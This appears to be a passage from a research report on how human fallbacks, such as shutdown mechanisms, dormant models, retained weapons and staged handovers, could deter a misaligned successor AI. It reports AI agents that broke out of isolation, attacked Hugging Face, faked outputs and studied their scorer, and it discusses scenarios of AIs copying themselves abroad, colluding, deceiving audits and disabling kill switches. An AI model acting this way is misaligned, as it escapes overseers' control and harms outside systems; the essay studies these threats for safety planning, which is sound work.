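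One result applies more easily to a successor AI. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held 57% of the total nuclear power and still lost every game against another model, because its opponents had learned that it would not use its weapons. A reserve could fail in the same way if the successor thought officials would never order its use. Earlier calculations showed that a low chance of use in peacetime reassures an AI that is willing to coexist. People would need to promise not to use the reserve in peacetime, without making the successor doubt that they would use it after an attack.

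### AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal research prototype, never intended for release, mainly drove the incident.

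According to an early press report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents were trying to steal solutions to the tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the scorer to read the records of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so they could have submitted the answers.

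No account of these incidents describes an attack on a fallback. The Decoder reports that similar cases at Anthropic also involved agents cheating on tasks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presents the OpenAI episode as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written before the attack on Hugging Face, states that METR knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

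Tampering with records came closest, because people would rely on them to decide when to use a fallback. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents, whose target was the scorer, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

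The incident does bear on secrecy. The agents attacked outside systems largely because they were wrong about a check they could not see. A successor that suspected a reserve but didn't know how it worked might likewise break into other systems to find out, which could do harm even if the successor never attacked the reserve. The parallel is only suggestive, because this is one incident and the hidden check was a scorer, not a weapon.

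The agents also showed little concern for their own survival. Some deliberately ruined their own chances on a task to gather information for the others, and some tried to trigger resets that would have wiped their recent memory. Threatening to stop one agent would have done little to deter it while the others could continue. METR's inquiry concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, so it can't rule out motives that appeared elsewhere.

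### Why these results may not apply to a successor

The models in the simulations were playing roles. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and Gemini often praised unpredictability as a tool in its written reasoning. Some of that praise may have come from the prompts. The scenarios about rising powers also told players that the opportunity might not come again, so it isn't surprising that preventive reasoning appeared in all of those games. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it.

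A model may also recognize that it is in a test. It could then behave better, or it could act out the drama that the scenario seems to suggest. In its June report, METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment and gave more attention to what agents did on real tasks. But awareness of a test doesn't guarantee good behavior. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, and they attacked because they were thinking about how they would be scored.

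The language models had little at stake, since losing a simulated war does not harm them. Stakes were also small in the experiments with people, which weakens the evidence, though it is hard to say whether the results overstate or understate people's willingness to strike first. Someone who would spend a little money to be safe from a stranger might hesitate to start a war, or might be far more frightened, and so more willing to strike, when millions of lives were in danger.

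The most serious gap is that the models had no lasting goals. A successor built to enforce a treaty would have a goal lasting decades, and it could compare attacking this year with attacking in ten years. Payne's models had only the goal the prompt gave them, and only for the length of a game. The Hugging Face agents came a little closer, because one agent's goal outlasted it, though that goal was only to pass a test. When the agent was running low on budget, it passed its research to another with the same task, which then organized hundreds of others.

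The models in these studies are also out of date. Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models he tested soon and to behave differently. His 21 games can't show which behaviors will persist in those versions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied a reserve's survivability and visibility independently. In the first-strike game, the reserve is visible to both players and never survives an attack. In Anthropic's scenario, the threat is visible and easy to stop, and in Payne's tournament, each state's forces have a fixed description. To separate deterrence from provocation, an experiment would need to vary both how easy the reserve is to destroy and whether the player knows about it.

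In one possible experiment, a player, who may be a person or a language model, could either coexist with the owner of a reserve or strike for complete control, which is worth 100 points. A computer program plays the owner by fixed rules that the player knows. If the player coexists, the program uses the reserve 40% of the time, in which case the player gets nothing. If the player strikes, the strike fails 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to the reserve, and it also fails whenever the reserve survives. Half the players are "contented" and get 95 points for undisturbed coexistence. The others are "ambitious" and get only 60.

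In the hidden condition, players learn that one game in ten includes a reserve, but not whether theirs does. Half of those reserves have a σ of 0.1 and half have a σ of 0.9. The table gives the expected points for waiting and striking, and the choice that maximizes them.

| Reserve | Contented player: wait / strike | Choice | Ambitious player: wait / strike | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 90 | Wait | 60 / 90 | Strike |
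| Known, σ = 0.1 | 57 / 81 | Strike | 36 / 81 | Strike |
| Known, σ = 0.9 | 57 / 9 | Wait | 36 / 9 | Wait |
| Hidden | 91.2 / 85.5 | Wait | 57.6 / 85.5 | Strike |

If a reserve provokes strikes, contented players would strike more often when they face a known and vulnerable reserve than when they face none. Ambitious players would strike less often when the known reserve is hard to destroy, if such a reserve deters them. If contented players struck even at a σ of 0.9, where striking loses them 48 points on average, they would probably be acting out of the kind of fear that Simunovic and colleagues found, or misunderstanding the odds. A short quiz before the game could help distinguish these two explanations.

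Each known reserve should come in two versions with the same chance of survival. In one, the player knows that the reserve is at one of ten sites but not which, and can destroy either nine sites or one. In the other, the player knows the exact site, but armor protects the reserve. Someone who only counts points should treat the two versions alike. If players attacked one version more often, they would be reacting to secrecy itself, which no calculation of σ would predict.

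That makes six conditions for each kind of player, or 12 groups. About 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in strikes from 10% to 25%, so the human version would need around 1,200 people. Language models could play many more games cheaply, but a thousand runs of one model with one prompt would show only how that model responds to that prompt. Researchers would need several models and several wordings, including a neutral one that mentions neither AI nor weapons. They could add the same conditions to an existing test such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers escalation, proliferation and arms control.

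A second stage could give players a third option, to object through an official channel and have an independent reviewer check the program's decision before it takes effect. If ambitious players used the channel and contented ones stopped attacking vulnerable reserves, a fair review would be an easy way to supplement physical protection. A third stage could replace the program with a human owner, which would bring back mutual fear. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) extends the first-strike game to an arms race, and a similar extension could let the owner spend money on protecting the reserve while the other player watched.

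Even then, the language models would be playing for points. A more realistic experiment would give a model a long task inside a sealed computer system, along with a real mechanism that could end the task, and record whether the model tampered with it. To partly make up for the models' lack of lasting goals, researchers could train some of them to keep a known goal from one session to the next. They would have to assume that the seal might fail, as OpenAI's isolation did, and keep the transcripts out of later training data so that future models didn't learn from them how to disable a reserve.

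## How different fallback designs compare in scenarios

No experiment has compared one fallback design with another, and most thinking about how they differ comes from scenarios. Writing a scenario can expose a gap in a plan because the writer has to give every event a date and a cause. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a struggle. Kokotajlo, a co-author, admitted this flaw when he commented on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this later scenario, Agent-4 expects the shutdown, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then sends more copies to cryptocurrency mines and small data centers around the world.

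A scenario tests whether the parts of a story are consistent, but not whether the story is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

### Surviving an attack and winning a war

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the jointly designed AI, again called Consensus-1, spends about three months covering the land with factories. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the attack succeeds too easily. The same scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he thought people with such technology would also have much better defenses.

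For example, Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, quick detection of infections threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, enough to stop even measles, which spreads from one person to about 15 others when nobody is immune. He argued that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he didn't expect people to win such a war cleanly.

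Buterin's argument assumes that Consensus-1 does not control every local security force, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. A joint successor could violate the first assumption from the start, because the settlement gives it hard power over both blocs. He also relies on the world's second-strongest AI to install many of the defenses, but there might not be one after a settlement.

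In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. But he distinguished stopping a decisive first blow from winning the war that follows. France might protect its power grid from hacking and still have to fight an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

Both men could be right. Suppose defenses give people a 70% chance of surviving the first attack but only a 10% chance of winning afterward. If the AI values a quick victory at 1, a victory after a long war at 0.7 and defeat at 0, attacking is worth about 0.74 to it. An AI that valued coexistence at 0.92 would therefore not attack, even though it would have a 93% chance of winning.

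They also disagreed about who would build the defenses. Kokotajlo expected misaligned AIs to be doing most of the research by then, and thought they could fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas and checking whether the AIs had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo replied that the company's staff would never agree on whether an omission showed bad intentions or just a difference of opinion. He also feared that aligned AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought a six-month delay mattered little when physical infrastructure takes years to build.

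Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, a few pages long and running to about 2035. He predicted that the dates wouldn't work. People might need trustworthy AI advisers to resist manipulation, but nobody could build them until 2028, and by then the misaligned AIs might already be undermining whoever tried. If Buterin ran into this problem, his defenses would come too late on that timeline, but they might still work if people built them earlier. Both men agree that longer timelines help the defense.

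### Kill switches as leverage and machines that need people

A kill switch can give people leverage over each other as well as over an AI. If developers, company directors and political leaders each held a switch for the same system, any one of them could threaten to use theirs unless the others dealt with a safety concern. The United States and China could each hold a switch for the other's leading AI systems, and an international agency could test the switches regularly.

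Giving the switch to more people also raises the chance of a mistake. If each of ten people has an independent 1% chance of using it wrongly, the chance that at least one will is almost 10%. In the earlier model, that risk was enough to make an AI that preferred coexistence attack a poorly protected reserve. Requiring any two people to act together would cut the risk to about 0.4%, but then one worried official could no longer force the others to listen.

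Another design keeps the AI's hardware dependent on human labor. Engineers could design data centers that stop working without human technicians, and governments could delay giving AIs control of power grids and robot factories. An AI that killed everyone would then eventually shut down too. Nobody would have to order retaliation, so there could be no false alarm. The AI also couldn't remove the threat with one strike, because it would first have to replace the workers with robots, which takes time and is hard to hide. In Mohseni's terms, this keeps θ low, which means the AI loses much of its productivity without people.

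But companies have strong commercial reasons to automate the same jobs, and the AI would need only the people who maintain its machines. If maintenance took a million workers, the AI could hold them captive and kill everyone else.

### Matching the response to the loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first distinguishes cases where people could regain control at an extremely high cost from cases where they could not regain it at all. Response plans help only when recovery is possible. Otherwise, people have to make recovery possible by preparing in advance.

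The framework then separates accidents from adversarial cases, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. An accident might involve many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, because they act fast and are easy to reset. In an adversarial case, officials should escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

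The mildest measures affect at most one data center. Intermediate ones restrict networks and computing more widely. The most severe shut down power and production, and could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medicine. Gruetzemacher thinks officials should use a measure only when the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage from the measure. A misaligned successor would be an adversarial case, and it might already run most of the infrastructure that officials would need to shut down.

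To defeat a misaligned successor, people must halt it and then find every copy. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when people relax their emergency measures. If a fallback has an 80% chance of halting the successor, and people then have a 50% chance of finding every copy, the fallback has a 40% chance of defeating the AI. The framework leaves out how people would detect the problem, which could be the hardest step with an AI that runs its own inspections.

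### Five designs compared

The table applies the earlier model of a vulnerable reserve to five designs, using invented numbers. Power is the chance that a working fallback defeats the AI, and wrongful use is the chance that the fallback goes off against a peaceful AI. The "ambitious" AI wants complete control and would attack people who had no fallback. It faces a 15% chance of replacement if it waits. The "coexisting" AI would leave such people alone. If the ambitious AI waits, people use their fallback half the time, unless the fallback is automatic retaliation, which goes off only after an attack or by mistake.

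| Design | Power | Survivability (σ) | Wrongful use | Ambitious AI | Coexisting AI | Chance of stopping the ambitious AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | – | – | – | Strikes | Peaceful | 10% |
| Shutdown mechanism | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10% | Strikes | Strikes | 13.6% |
| Dormant copies of earlier AIs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2% | Strikes | Peaceful | 23.5% |
| Retained weapons | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5% | Waits | Peaceful | 40.5% |
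| Automatic retaliation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15% | Waits | Peaceful | 22.7% |
| Passive resilience | 0 | – | 0% | Strikes | Peaceful | 10% |

A fallback deters if it makes the ambitious AI wait, and provokes if it makes the coexisting AI strike. The ranking of the designs would change with different assumed numbers, so it is less useful than the levels at which each design starts or stops working.

### Shutdown mechanisms at the successor's data centers

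A shutdown mechanism at the successor's own data centers is powerful, but the successor could easily disable it because it runs the buildings. In the table, the mechanism provokes the coexisting AI and fails to deter the ambitious one. It would stop provoking the coexisting AI if σ rose above about 0.07, and would deter the ambitious one if σ rose above about 0.54. Defenders of this design have to explain why the successor wouldn't disable the mechanism before anyone could use it.

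Their best answer is to make the robots stop unless people keep renewing permission to run. Gruetzemacher suggests building robot hardware to require regular cryptographic authorization from a site that people control. Destroying the site would stop the robots, so the AI would have to capture it or forge the authorization, which could be much harder than destroying the site. If this raised σ to 0.7, neither AI in the table would strike. The drawback is that a storm or a technical fault at the site could also stop every robot, including those that deliver food.

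### Dormant copies of earlier AIs

In the table, dormant copies of each side's earlier AI neither deter nor provoke a first strike, because they are too weak a threat to the ambitious AI and people are unlikely to start them up by mistake. They still more than double the chance of stopping the ambitious AI, compared with having no fallback. They would deter it if σ rose from 0.5 to about 0.66. Adding storage sites with their own hardware might be enough to raise it that far.

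The harder objection is that the copies may be misaligned too. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, China keeps frozen copies of Agent-4 in case it changes its mind. It does not know that Agent-4 is already working against it. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 would be an equally poor fallback, because it secretly helped design the successor that betrayed China.

In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Lukas Finnveden worried that several misaligned AIs could work together against people and divide what they won. Davidson replied that only one of them would have to expose the others, and that people could offer it a deal. Finnveden favored offering deals but doubted that people would credibly offer enough. Governments could instead store models that predate the two AIs that designed the successor. These older models would be less likely to share the successor's goals, but they would be weaker.

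### Weapons kept by each power

Weapons that each power keeps outside the successor's control do best in the table, provided they are as hard to find as submarines at sea. They deter the ambitious AI without provoking the coexisting one. They would still deter the ambitious AI if their power fell from 0.6 to about 0.17, as long as σ stayed at 0.8. Kokotajlo's point about France is that the weapons' power could fall much further than that as the successor's industry grew.

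Defenders also have to explain why the rivals wouldn't use these weapons on each other. A force that could destroy the successor's data centers could probably destroy cities too. A smaller arsenal, suited to attacking data centers, would threaten the other country less.

An AI with copies in many places might not fear the weapons much. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, an aligned American AI, Elara-3, warns that Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, lack human leaders' fear of retaliation. Agent-4 and Deep-2 control large arsenals but estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, so they bargain. Although they would probably have lost a war, they get three quarters of the universe beyond Earth because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. People who threatened a successor with retained weapons would have the same disadvantage if it knew how much they wanted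 to avoid using them.

### Automatic retaliation

Automatic retaliation, like the Soviet Perimeter system, removes any doubt about whether leaders would dare to respond. In the table, it makes a first strike as unattractive as retained weapons do. But it leaves people much less likely to stop the ambitious AI, because the system does nothing while that AI waits. A successor that gradually made itself indispensable without attacking anyone would not trigger it.

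The risk of a false alarm also accumulates over time. A system with a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year has about a 39% chance of doing so within fifty years. To keep the fifty-year risk below 5%, the annual risk must be no more than about 0.1%. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down power and production, because a false alarm could be very destructive. He allows a possible exception for triggers with extreme thresholds, in cases where people have already lost the ability to respond.

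Defenders would need sensors that the successor couldn't deceive. A misaligned successor might hide its own attack from the sensors, or fake an attack so that the retaliation destroyed something the AI wanted gone.

### Passive resilience

Passive resilience, such as isolated food, power and communications systems, can't harm the successor, so it gives the AI no reason to fear people. This fits Buterin's advice that defenses should "armor the sheep" and do less to "hunt down all the wolves". In the table, passive resilience neither deters nor provokes, but this assumes a first strike is as likely to succeed as it would be without those systems. If better-prepared people raised the chance of the strike failing from 10% to more than 15%, the ambitious AI would wait. None of the other designs can make war less attractive to the AI without also making peace riskier for it.

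Whether bunkers would raise an attack's chance of failure depends on what the AI counts as failure. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, argued that an AI could ignore people in bunkers for decades, because they would reveal themselves as soon as they tried to build anything. If the AI wanted only land and factories, its attack could succeed even if a million people survived underground. Defenders have to show that the survivors could stop the AI from getting what it wanted.

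Passive resilience might work better alongside a weapon. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to shut down networks or power if they knew people would still have food and medicine, so the AI would take the threat more seriously. That helps deter a first strike. But a peaceful AI might also notice that its operators were becoming less reluctant to shut it down.

### Handing over power in stages

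People should build most of these fallbacks before the successor has any power. Another reason for this, from the argument between Kokotajlo and Davidson, is that once the successor has power, people would probably need AIs to help build defenses, and those AIs could quietly leave out the parts that mattered.

Governments could also hand over power gradually. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the AIs need almost a year to manufacture enough chips for Consensus-1. Until the first chips arrive, the treaty relies on cruder measures, including shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to return to their takeover plan if the treaty fails. Human governments could likewise keep their own reserves until the successor had passed each stage.

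Suppose people hand over control to a misaligned successor in four stages, and its chance of winning a war rises from 10% in the first to 30%, 60% and finally 90%. Between stages, auditors have a 20% chance of discovering the misalignment in time to stop the AI. The AI does best to wait for the last stage, which gives it about a 46% chance of taking over. If the auditors' chance is 40%, the AI does best to attack in the third stage, and its chance of taking over falls to about 22%. Better audits provoke an earlier attack here, but people are much more likely to survive it. If they had handed over everything at once, the AI would have had a 90% chance of taking over.

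This calculation assumes each audit gives people an independent chance of catching the AI. An AI that can deceive the first audit can probably deceive the others, so repeating the same test would add little. Governments should use different audit methods at each stage and delay giving the successor control of anything that would help it find the reserve, such as ports and satellites.

The stages might also pass too quickly. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small initial agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very fast by human standards, because rivals who find an acceptable deal would rather make it permanent than leave the balance of power open to challenge. A treaty could set a minimum time between stages, but leaders pleased with the first results would be tempted to shorten it.

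### Announced end dates

Governments might announce that they will dismantle their reserve after ten years of good behavior. A coexisting AI would find this reassuring, since the risk of wrongful use would eventually end. But the ambitious AI would also behave well for ten years. Striking now, against the retained weapons in the table, is worth about 0.47 to it, while waiting until the weapons are gone and then striking is worth about 0.66 if people have a 3% chance each year of discovering and stopping it.

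People would therefore learn little about the successor's goals from ten peaceful years, and they would need another way to check those goals before giving up the reserve.

An end date for the successor itself creates the opposite incentive, because the AI has to act before that date. Gruetzemacher notes that AIs that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. On the last day, even an AI with a 5% chance of winning might think it had nothing to lose by attacking. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

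Governments could instead hold a lottery each year with a 10% chance of replacement. The successor would still last ten years on average, but replacement would not be certain in any year. An AI that expected a 90% chance of surviving the next lottery would have more to lose by attacking.

It might be safer to end the reserve when a condition is met than on a fixed date. Both governments could agree to keep it until each was satisfied that new methods could reliably identify the successor's goals. A misaligned AI might try to corrupt those methods, but it couldn't get rid of the reserve just by waiting.
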